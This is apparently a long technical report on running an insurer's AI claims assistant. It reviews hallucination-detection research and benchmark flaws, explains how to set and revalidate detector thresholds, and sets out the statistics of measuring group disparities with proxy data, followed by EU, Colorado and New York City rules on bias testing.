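The labels behind these results are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. They consider the probes too unreliable for production.

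A semantic entropy probe combines two of the approaches. It is trained to predict, from the model's activations in a single answer, how much repeated answers would disagree. This avoids the extra computation of sampling those answers, but because the probe imitates semantic entropy, it will tend to miss the same errors, which are the ones the model repeats consistently.

### PARALLAX and benchmarks that contain the answer

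Many published detectors have reached an AUROC above 0.9. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of this apparent success comes from how researchers built the test collections. They ran 22 methods on six collections with Llama 3.3 70B, then a few of those methods on two of the collections with eleven other open-weight models.

In four of the collections (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt included both a correct answer and a false one. A detector can do well by picking up differences in wording. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares the words of the answers and uses nothing from inside the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

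The baseline uses the reference answer, so its high scores are not surprising. In a more convincing test, DRIFT, a probe the two researchers designed, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual form but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers without the reference in the prompt.

The other two collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, do not put the correct answer in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on these two and on TruthfulQA, the collection among the first four whose wording gives away the least. SAPLMA is a linear probe from 2023.

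| Method | Signal | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Probe trained on labels | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Probe trained on labels | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Probe trained on disagreement | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of the model's own verdict | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
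| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Word comparison | None (baseline) | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not applicable |

The probes trained on labels did well on HaluBench with every model, averaging 0.88 across the twelve models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that on RAGTruth all the methods, including the probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

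The paper's results table contradicts that range, because it also lists RAGTruth scores of 0.39 for a probe called PRISM and 0.78 for a method that measures how much the activations vary across ten samples. If the 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is easier than the paper concludes. The paper also gives two figures for the word comparison on HaluBench, about 0.50 in a diagram and 0.77 in the table. If the table is right, wording helps identify fabricated answers on HaluBench too, and the probes score only 0.14 higher than the word comparison.

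The study uses small samples, 500 answers each from HaluBench and RAGTruth, and sets aside a fifth of each for testing. On RAGTruth's roughly 100 test answers, a detector that guesses at random could score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62. An automated judge labeled HaluBench's answers, so a probe trained on those labels may partly have learned what that judge tends to reject.

SelfCheckGPT's low scores are also open to doubt. The paper describes ten random samples per question, but its technical notes list a temperature of zero for all text generation. If that setting applied to the ten samples, they would have been nearly identical, and SelfCheckGPT, which relies on disagreement among samples, would have had almost nothing to measure.

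The twelve models had 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and the tests were in English. The study doesn't cover commercial hosted models, which most deployers use.

DRIFT's results on transfer between datasets matter most to an insurer. It scored 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth. With the datasets swapped, it scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing. A vendor's probe may therefore be useless on an insurer's questions, even if it did well on the vendor's own.

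The advantage of probes trained on labels fits a theoretical result. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying a language from samples of it, a classic problem in learning theory that is impossible to solve in most cases. Detection becomes possible when the detector also learns from examples labelled as incorrect. The proof concerns what a detector can eventually achieve with unlimited examples, so it does not establish how many examples an insurer would need.

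### Why other studies reach different results

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. The main tests used two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

| Detector | Access needed | Question answering | RAGTruth |
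|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | Text | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CCS (probe) | Activations | 0.54–0.62 | 0.54–0.57 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | Activations | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND (probe) | Activations | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 |

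Detectors with more access to the model could perform better, but did not always do so. The best probes beat every other method, while CCS did worse than asking the model how confident it was. On the smallest model, detectors at every level of access averaged 0.66 across all collections.

The two studies report very different scores on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in one and at least 0.70 in the other, and MIND scored 0.51 in one and up to 0.84 in the other. Three differences could explain the gap.

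The first is who wrote the answers. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by six older models in 2023. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use those labels, so Llama 3.3 must have been reading other models' text. Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers. Whether a model wrote the text being checked matters a great deal for token probabilities, but probably less for probes. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text from another, its AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

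The studies also labelled answers differently. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and excluded the abstentions. In the other study, people labelled the answers. A model's labels may follow patterns that are easier for a probe to learn than those in human labels.

The labels also mean different things, because RAGTruth counts true statements as hallucinations when the passage doesn't support them. A model may well have high confidence in a true fact that the passage omits, so its internal state gives little sign that the statement should be flagged. Running the same detectors on the same answers with both sets of labels would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

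The OpenHalDet results call for caution because none of the more than 500 scores in the main table is below 0.50. Useless detectors should score slightly below that about half the time. The researchers may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked answers backwards, which would make the weakest detectors look a little better than they are.

Published scores for the same detection method vary widely, even on the same model and questions. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, report an AUROC of 0.71 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports 0.83, and Obeso and colleagues report 0.91. Each team chose its own prompts, samples and labels.

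*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the labels alone can matter. Many studies had automatically labelled an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Concrete tiles of this kind can usually last for about 50 years." Two of the answer's twelve words match the reference, so its precision is 2/12, its recall is 2/2 and its ROUGE-L score is 0.29. The rule therefore labels a correct answer as a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

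A detector that only detects long answers will score well under this rule. The researchers replaced the ROUGE labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed far better with three human annotators on 200 answers chosen to include many disputed cases. For Mistral 7B on real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower score, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score. The AUROC of semantic entropy changed less, and for Llama on TriviaQA it rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

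Even with the better labels, length still helped identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Before paying for a detector, an insurer should therefore check that it does clearly better than a simple word count on the insurer's own answers.

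Tong and colleagues offer another explanation for conflicting results, which is that collections contain different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | How it might arise with the roof tiles | Signal that should work best |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model has not learned how long tiles last, and guesses | Disagreement or a probe |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false figure and always repeats it | An outside source |
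| Distraction | The model has learned the right figure, but a word in the question makes it give the figure for slate | Removing the word and asking again |
| Unstable reasoning | The model makes a slip in working out the roof's age | Disagreement or a probe |

By their count, wrong knowledge caused 47.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on TriviaQA but only 7.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Disagreement should therefore detect errors better on GSM8K. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was higher on GSM8K (0.79) than on TriviaQA (0.75), as predicted, but semantic entropy's was lower (0.50 versus 0.71).

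Tong and colleagues propose a method that removes the most influential word from a question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. It scored 0.95 on TriviaQA, where distraction caused 11% of errors, but only 0.75 on GSM8K, where distraction caused 47%, even though it should do best where distraction is common. The four categories help show what each signal can miss, but they don't yet predict which detector will perform best on a given dataset.

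### Real conversations

Researchers chose or wrote the questions in most of these collections. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses 400 conversations from a public archive of real chats with 25 models between April and August 2023. The resulting collection, AuthenHallu, contains 800 question-answer pairs, all labelled by hand. The labellers found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these rates are out of date.

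Of the 251 bad answers, 157 conflicted with known facts and 85 conflicted with the user's request, for instance by answering a different question. A model can ignore a request in the same way every time, so repeated sampling may not reveal this kind of error.

In AuthenHallu, Ren and colleagues tested only judge models, so their results don't show which of the three signals works best in real use. They gave six open-weight models each question and answer, without a source, and asked whether the answer contained a hallucination. The best, Qwen3 32B, caught 65% of the hallucinated answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged did contain a hallucination. Gemma 3 27B caught 72%, but only 54% of its flags were correct. A majority vote among several judges did no better than Qwen3 32B alone.

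These figures imply that Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 17% of the good answers. If only 2% of the insurer's answers were bad, about 7% of the answers flagged by such a judge would actually be bad. Current judge models are stronger than these six and may do considerably better.

Even careful human readers also often cannot tell whether an answer is wrong without a source. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations and agreed only moderately. They averaged 0.74 against one another on F1, which combines precision and recall, while Qwen3 scored 0.64 against the final labels.

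### What a deployer can use today

Perplexity is the cheapest option for an insurer that rents its model, if the provider returns token probabilities. It needs no extra calls and adds almost no delay. In the OpenHalDet tests, it did at least as well on question answering as SelfCheckGPT, which needed five extra answers to each question.

If the provider returns only text, the insurer can measure how well repeated answers to the same question agree. Ten extra answers to each question would mean a million more answers a month. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes up to 90 comparisons, because there are 45 pairs and the detector must test entailment in both directions. The insurer can request the ten answers at the same time, so the customer waits for roughly one more answer and the comparisons, but the insurer still pays for all ten. Generating extra answers only when the original contains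 an important statement with no source would make more sense. If 5% of answers do, the extra answers fall to 50,000 a month.

Sampling fewer answers takes less compute but gives a coarser score. Five answers can form seven combinations of group sizes, from all alike to all different, so an entropy based on those counts has only seven possible values.

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use a probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SAPLMA took about 0.1 seconds per answer and DRIFT 1.2 seconds, not counting the time to obtain the activations. On TruthfulQA, both came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples. The main expense is therefore paying people to label a few hundred of the insurer's own answers, including enough wrong ones to train the probe.

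An insurer that uses a hosted model could run its answers through an open-weight model fitted with a probe. This takes one extra pass over the text and generates no new answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this only between open-weight models. They found that probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller model with the probe had not learned the facts needed to check the text. The gap between a small open-weight model and a leading hosted model would be much wider.

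Whichever signal the insurer uses, a flag is only a reason to look further, and the best next step is usually to search for a source. If the assistant can't find one for the lifetime of concrete tiles, it should leave the figure out of the recommendation or mark it for the claims handler to check. Stopping every doubtful answer would also block many correct ones. When Obeso and colleagues made a model decline to answer whenever a probe's score was too high, a worthwhile reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

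### Why the threshold has to be set again

A detector gives each answer a score and flags those above a threshold that the deployer has to choose. Published AUROC figures don't help with that choice, because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that uncertainty-based methods are highly sensitive to the threshold.

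Suppose the insurer flags answers with a semantic entropy above 0.5 nats. When its current model gives a false answer, ten samples typically split 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, an entropy of 0.90, so the insurer flags the answer. The provider then releases a more consistent version, whose false answers typically split 9 and 1. Their entropy is 0.33, so they are no longer flagged. If the new version's correct answers all score zero, the detector still ranks every false answer above every correct one, giving an AUROC of 1.0, even though the old threshold flags none of the false answers.

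The right threshold also depends on the task. Answers about an excess should hardly vary, so even one differing answer in ten may be worth flagging. Answers to requests for general advice vary naturally, so the same threshold would flag most of them. The consequences of an error also matter, since a false alarm on a refused claim takes a few minutes of a claims handler's time, while a missed fabrication may deprive a customer of a payment.

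To set a threshold, the insurer can have staff label a sample of answers for one task and one model version. It then scores the good answers and chooses the value that 10% of them exceed. This sets the false-positive rate at about 10%, and the labelled bad answers can be used to estimate recall. With 200 good answers, the true false-positive rate could be from about 6% to 14%. A stricter target needs far more labels because, at a false-positive rate of 1.8%, for example, only three or four of the 200 would exceed the threshold.

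The insurer should record the threshold in its audit trail with the rest of the approved configuration, and keep the questions and correct answers from the labelled sample. When the model version changes, it can ask the new version the same questions, label the new answers and set the threshold again before relying on the detector.

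## How can unequal treatment be measured in live use?

A log can show that the assistant recommended refusing an older customer's roof claim, and a grounding check can test whether the policy supports the refusal. To learn whether the assistant recommends refusing older customers' claims too often, the insurer has to count its recommendations over many claims and compare age groups.

### What to count

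For claims, the insurer can count how often the assistant recommends payment, recommends refusal, or escalates to a specialist without a recommendation for each customer group. It needs all three figures because two groups with the same refusal rate may have different escalation rates, and customers whose claims go to specialists wait longer. It should count the claims handlers' final decisions separately, since a handler may correct or widen a gap between groups in the assistant's drafts.

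Since customers' questions don't end in approvals, the insurer can instead compare how often the assistant declines to answer each group, how often it passes them to an employee, and how good its answers are. Using a detector to measure quality is risky because its error rates may differ between Spanish and English answers. Having people grade a sample of answers from each group avoids this problem, provided they judge both languages equally well.

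Three common measures compare two groups. The gap in selection rates is the difference between the shares of each group that get the favourable result, such as a recommendation to pay a claim. The selection ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. The gap in error rates is the difference in how often the assistant is wrong about each group, for instance in the share of valid claims it recommends refusing.

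Many organisations compare the selection ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies use these 1978 guidelines to judge hiring tests, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a test disadvantages a group. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines as an apparent attack on "disparate impact", the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. An insurer may still use the ratio as a rough screen for its claims decisions, although the guidelines never applied to them.

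The three measures can give conflicting results. In the table, each group filed 1,000 claims of each type, and the assistant never recommends paying an invalid claim.

| Type of claim | Recommended for payment, younger | Recommended for payment, older | Gap | Ratio | Valid claims wrongly refused, younger | Valid claims wrongly refused, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 72.0% | 60.0% | 12 points | 0.83 | 4% | 4% |
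| Lost phones | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.4 points | 0.75 | 4% | 4% |
| Water leaks | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 points | 1.00 | 4% | 20% |

Storm damage claims have the largest gap in payment rates but pass the four-fifths test, while lost phone claims fail it with a gap of 2.4 points. Water leak claims show no disparity on either measure, yet the assistant wrongly refuses valid claims from older customers five times as often. Older customers filed more valid leak claims (750, against 625), and the extra wrongful refusals happened to make the two payment rates equal.

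The ratio also depends on which result the insurer counts. The refusal rates are 28% and 40% for storm damage, a ratio of 0.70, and 90.4% and 92.8% for lost phones, a ratio of 0.97. Comparing refusals reverses both verdicts. The insurer should therefore report the rates themselves and use the ratio only as an extra.

Error rates come closest to measuring unfair treatment, but calculating them requires someone to find out which claims were valid. Complaints are a poor substitute for this check. If older customers appeal less often, more of the mistakes against them stay hidden, and the gap in error rates between groups will look smaller than it is. Handlers therefore have to re-examine a random sample of refusals from each group, whether or not the customer complained.

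### Why a gap does not identify its cause

Payment rates of 70% for younger customers and 60% for older ones can arise even if the assistant treats every kind of claim alike:

| | Storm claims paid | Wear-and-tear claims paid | Share of claims about storms | Overall payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger customers | 80% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Older customers | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The whole gap comes from the mix of claims. Comparing claims of the same type removes it, but this adjustment can also hide unfair treatment. If the assistant classifies claims as storm damage or wear, it may misclassify older customers' storm damage as wear. The payment rates within each category would then look equal even though the assistant had treated the groups differently. The insurer should adjust only for facts that the assistant did not determine, such as the weather on the day of the loss.

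Other parts of the service can also cause a gap. Older customers may hold older policies that exist only as poor scans, so the search fetches the wrong passages. They may also report claims by telephone, and a clerk's short summary gives the model less evidence than a customer's own account. With a complete log, the insurer can compare the groups at each stage and see where the gap first appears.

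The insurer can isolate the assistant's effect most directly by having handlers decide a random share of claims without seeing its draft. If the payment gap is 10 points both with and without the drafts, the assistant is probably not adding to it, although the handlers themselves may be biased. This test needs a lot of data because it compares two gaps, each with its own sampling error. To test whether the model reacts to a sign of group membership in a particular claim, such as a name, the insurer can instead change that detail and run the claim again.

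### How many cases a comparison needs

Before it compares two groups, the insurer has to choose how often it can tolerate each kind of mistake. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size when it does exist. For payment rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

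n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. To tell 50% from 45%, the insurer needs

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

cases in each group. If one group makes up 5% of the traffic, collecting 1,560 of its cases takes about 31,000 cases in all. Suppose that 10,000 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly outputs are recommendations on claims. The insurer would then wait about three months.

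That total is somewhat cautious. By the time the insurer has 1,560 cases from the small group, it has nearly 30,000 from everyone else, so it knows the larger group's rate almost exactly. If it uses all of the larger group's cases, it needs only about 820 from the small group, or roughly 16,000 cases in all. However, several claims from one customer or one storm tend to have the same result, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated claims.

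Detecting a smaller gap takes many more cases. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the cases needed, to about 6,300 per group. Error rates are difficult to compare because people have to label the cases. To tell a wrongful refusal rate of 4% from one of 6%, the insurer needs about 1,860 claims in each group that a person has confirmed were valid.

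The four-fifths test does not account for sample size. Suppose an insurer has thousands of claims from one group but only 20 from the other, and both groups have a true payment rate of 50%. By chance alone, the smaller group's observed payment rate will fall below four-fifths of the larger group's about 13% of the time.

### Why weekly checks raise so many false alarms

A dashboard that updates weekly might show five measures for four groups, which makes 20 comparisons a week. If each is tested at the 5% level, no real gaps exist and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Over a year the insurer would make 1,040 comparisons and get about 52 false alarms.

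Weekly checks also miss most real gaps. A group that makes up 5% of claims files only about 115 a week, so a true gap of 5 points would reach the 5% significance level in only about 18% of weeks. If one of the 20 comparisons has such a gap and the other 19 have none, the insurer can expect 0.18 real alarms a week and 0.95 false ones, so about one alarm in six is real.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Testing each of the 20 comparisons at 0.25% brings the weekly chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But the number of cases needed to tell a 50% rate from a 45% rate rises from 1,560 to about 2,970 per group, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is still about 93%.

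The insurer would do better to pick a few important comparisons in advance, such as refusals by age and by ethnicity, and test them every quarter. It can still look at the other figures each week, as long as it tests any unusual one on the next quarter's data before drawing a conclusion. Retesting on the same data would give the same result even if it were a coincidence.

### When the insurer does not know who belongs to which group

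An insurer usually knows its customers' ages but rarely records their ethnicity, religion or disabilities. It can fill in the missing data in three ways, each of which introduces its own errors.

The simplest way to learn customers' ethnicity is to ask them. Self-reported ethnicity is usually the best measure, but many people won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. If customers with refused claims are less willing to fill in a form, the survey will underrepresent the people most affected. The insurer should ask before it decides the claim, explain that the answer has no effect on the decision, and keep the answer where neither the assistant nor the handler can see it.

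The insurer could also match its customers to records that somebody else holds, such as a public register that includes ethnicity. This avoids a new survey, but people who have moved or changed their names are harder to match, and the law may forbid this use of the records.

The last option is to use a proxy. In the United States, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood. It starts with the share of people with that surname in each ethnic group, according to census data. It then multiplies each share by the fraction of that group's whole population who live in the neighbourhood, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

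Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname belong to a minority group, and the customer's neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of the country's members of that group and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Share of people with the surname | Fraction of the group living in the neighbourhood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.0012 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 33% |

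The method assumes that, within an ethnic group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It works best for groups with distinctive surnames or separate neighbourhoods, and it tends to misclassify people who took a spouse's surname or live in mixed areas. It also can't identify characteristics that names and addresses don't reveal, such as most disabilities.

### How much proxy errors shrink a gap

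The insurer might compare payment rates by labelling each customer with the more probable group. Some labels will be wrong, so each labelled group will contain people from the other. Let a be the share of customers labelled as minority who are in the minority, and b the share of customers labelled as other who are not in the minority. Let m be the true payment rate for minority customers and r the true rate for everyone else.

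Assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that minority customers with the wrong label have the same payment rate as those with the right one, and likewise for everyone else. Then

rate among those labelled minority = a × m + (1 − a) × r

rate among those labelled other = b × r + (1 − b) × m

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (r − m)

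With a = 0.80 and b = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.75. If the true rates are 45% and 50%, the insurer will measure 46% and 49.75%, so the 5-point gap appears as 3.75 points. Dividing the measured gap by 0.75 recovers the true gap, but it also increases the sampling error in the same proportion, so the insurer needs about 2,780 labelled customers per group instead of 1,560.

A proxy's multiplier also changes from one set of customers to another, because a, the precision of the minority label, depends on how common the minority is. The values of 0.80 and 0.95 would come from a proxy that labels 80% of minority customers correctly and 5% of the others wrongly, in a population that is 20% minority. If only 5% of the insurer's customers belong to the minority, the same proxy has a ≈ 0.46 and b ≈ 0.99. The multiplier falls to 0.45, and the 5-point gap is measured as 2.2 points. Accuracy figures from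 a national test can therefore mislead an insurer whose customer mix differs from the test population.

### What happens when proxy errors are related to the outcome

A customer's postcode can predict both their ethnicity and the outcome of their claim. Suppose 1,000 customers file a claim, 200 of them from the minority, and the proxy labels everyone in one district as minority. That district has 160 minority customers and 40 non-minority customers. The remaining 40 minority customers and 760 non-minority customers live elsewhere. This again gives a = 0.80 and b = 0.95.

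Houses in the district are older, and the assistant recommends paying 40% of claims there and 50% elsewhere, regardless of ethnicity. Comparing the district with other areas, the insurer measures a gap of 10 points. The true rate is 42% for the minority, because a fifth of them live elsewhere, and 49.5% for everyone else, so the true gap is 7.5 points. The proxy exaggerates the gap here, and dividing by 0.75 would worsen the estimate to 13.3 points.

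Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed this problem and tested their analysis on public data about US mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning each applicant to a racial group by a probability threshold generally overstated the gap between groups, by an amount that varied strongly with the threshold. They proposed weighting applicants by probability instead, so that someone with an 80% probability of belonging to the minority counts as 0.8 of a minority applicant and 0.2 of a non-minority applicant.

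The weighted estimate is correct if, among people with the same proxy value, the outcome is unrelated to their actual group. That holds when only the district matters. It fails when the assistant treats minority customers worse than their own neighbours, which is the very thing the insurer most wants to detect. Both situations are possible with the 1,000 customers in the example:

| What affects the payment rate | True gap | Gap measured with labels | Gap measured with weights |
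|---|---|---|---|
| Only the customer's ethnicity | 5 points | 3.75 points | 2.8 points |
| Only the customer's district | 7.5 points | 10 points | 7.5 points |

On the mortgage data, the weighted method tended to understate the gap. An insurer could calculate both estimates, but the true gap does not always lie between them. In the first row of the table, for example, both are too low.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou show in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that if one dataset contains proxies and outcomes, and another contains proxies and ethnicity, combining them generally cannot determine the true gap in outcomes between ethnic groups, whatever the method and however large the datasets. Many different gaps fit the same data, and the paper gives ways to calculate their full range.

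The range can be very wide. In the district, the assistant recommended paying 80 claims. Anywhere from none to 40 of those could have come from the 40 customers outside the minority, which leaves between 40 and 80 for minority customers. Elsewhere, anywhere from none to all of the 40 minority customers could have had a recommendation to pay. Between 40 and 120 of the 200 minority customers therefore had one, a rate of 20% to 60%. As that rate rises, the rate for everyone else falls from 55% to 45%. The data fit any gap from 35 percentage points against the minority to 15 in its favour.

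Most of that range is implausible, and reasonable assumptions will narrow it. The better remedy is for the insurer to ask a random sample of customers for their ethnicity, so that it has the proxy, the true group and the outcome for the same people. It can then check whether mislabelled minority customers get different results from correctly labelled ones. Without such a sample, a small measured gap is weak evidence that the assistant treats groups equally.

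### What EU law allows

EU data protection law bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, so a deployer could not rely on it to check its own service.

The July 2026 amendments replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in the preamble that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can be biased, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The wider coverage matters to the insurer because its claims assistant may well not count as high-risk.

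The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All covered organisations must meet six conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a | What it would mean for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It should first consider tests that need no real customer's ethnicity |
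| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | It stores ethnicity under a code, apart from the claim file |
| Strict, documented control of access | Claims handlers cannot open the data |
| No transmission to other parties or access by them | It cannot send the data to the company that rents out its model |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can keep totals for later comparison, but not each customer's ethnicity |
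| A record of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | It writes down its reasons when it plans the test |

Some of these conditions make continuous monitoring difficult. An outside auditor may be unable to see the individual data, and nobody can recalculate the published gap once the insurer deletes them. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the conditions, since the result is still information about a person's ethnicity. Age and sex are not special categories, so the insurer can compare those groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

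Two data protection bodies objected to parts of the first draft. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted in January 2026, they supported the wider exception in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the processing does. But they asked lawmakers to restore the "strictly necessary" test, which the draft had lowered to "necessary". They also wanted the exception for systems outside the high-risk list to be limited to cases where the risk of harm was "sufficiently serious", with examples. They added that the word "may" left it unclear whether organisations were allowed or obliged to look for bias.

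Lawmakers accepted much of this. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both the Council and the Parliament restored the standard of strict necessity. The preamble now includes the example about permits, and Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. But the final text omits the phrase "sufficiently serious", so an organisation still has to judge for itself whether a possible bias justifies collecting such sensitive data. The insurer now has a legal basis for testing its assistant by ethnicity.

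### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to look for bias. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

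According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the legislature removed the duty of care that required developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also removed the requirements for deployers to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and ended the reports to the attorney general. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, regards these as important safeguards, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), written for companies that must comply, calls them burdensome. Both agree that the new act is mainly about disclosure to the people affected.

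The act covers automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, health care and insurance. A deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against the consumer, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The consumer can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and request a "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

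Developers must describe their product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. They must also tell deployers about material updates, which would help an insurer whose provider changes a model without changing its name. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years. The act lists version identifiers and change logs as examples of these records, but does not require developers or deployers to record results by group.

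Discrimination remains unlawful under other Colorado laws, and complying with the act is no defence. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the act voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. A deployer therefore still has a reason to measure gaps in how its system treats different groups, although it may worry that a plaintiff will later use the measurements against it.

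The act seems to cover the claims assistant, because it names claims adjudication as a covered decision and a recommendation can count as a material influence even when a person makes the final choice. But it deems insurers compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate Colorado law that prohibits unfair discrimination through algorithms and external consumer data. An insurer's duties on claims would then come from that law, though the new act would still apply if the insurer used AI to screen job applicants.

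Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until a grace period provision expires in 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Enforcement may start slowly. In the xAI case, a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. As of 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline.

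### How New York City has enforced its bias-audit law

New York City requires companies to measure outcomes, but only in hiring and promotion. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use automated employment decision tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use such a tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Violations carry civil penalties.

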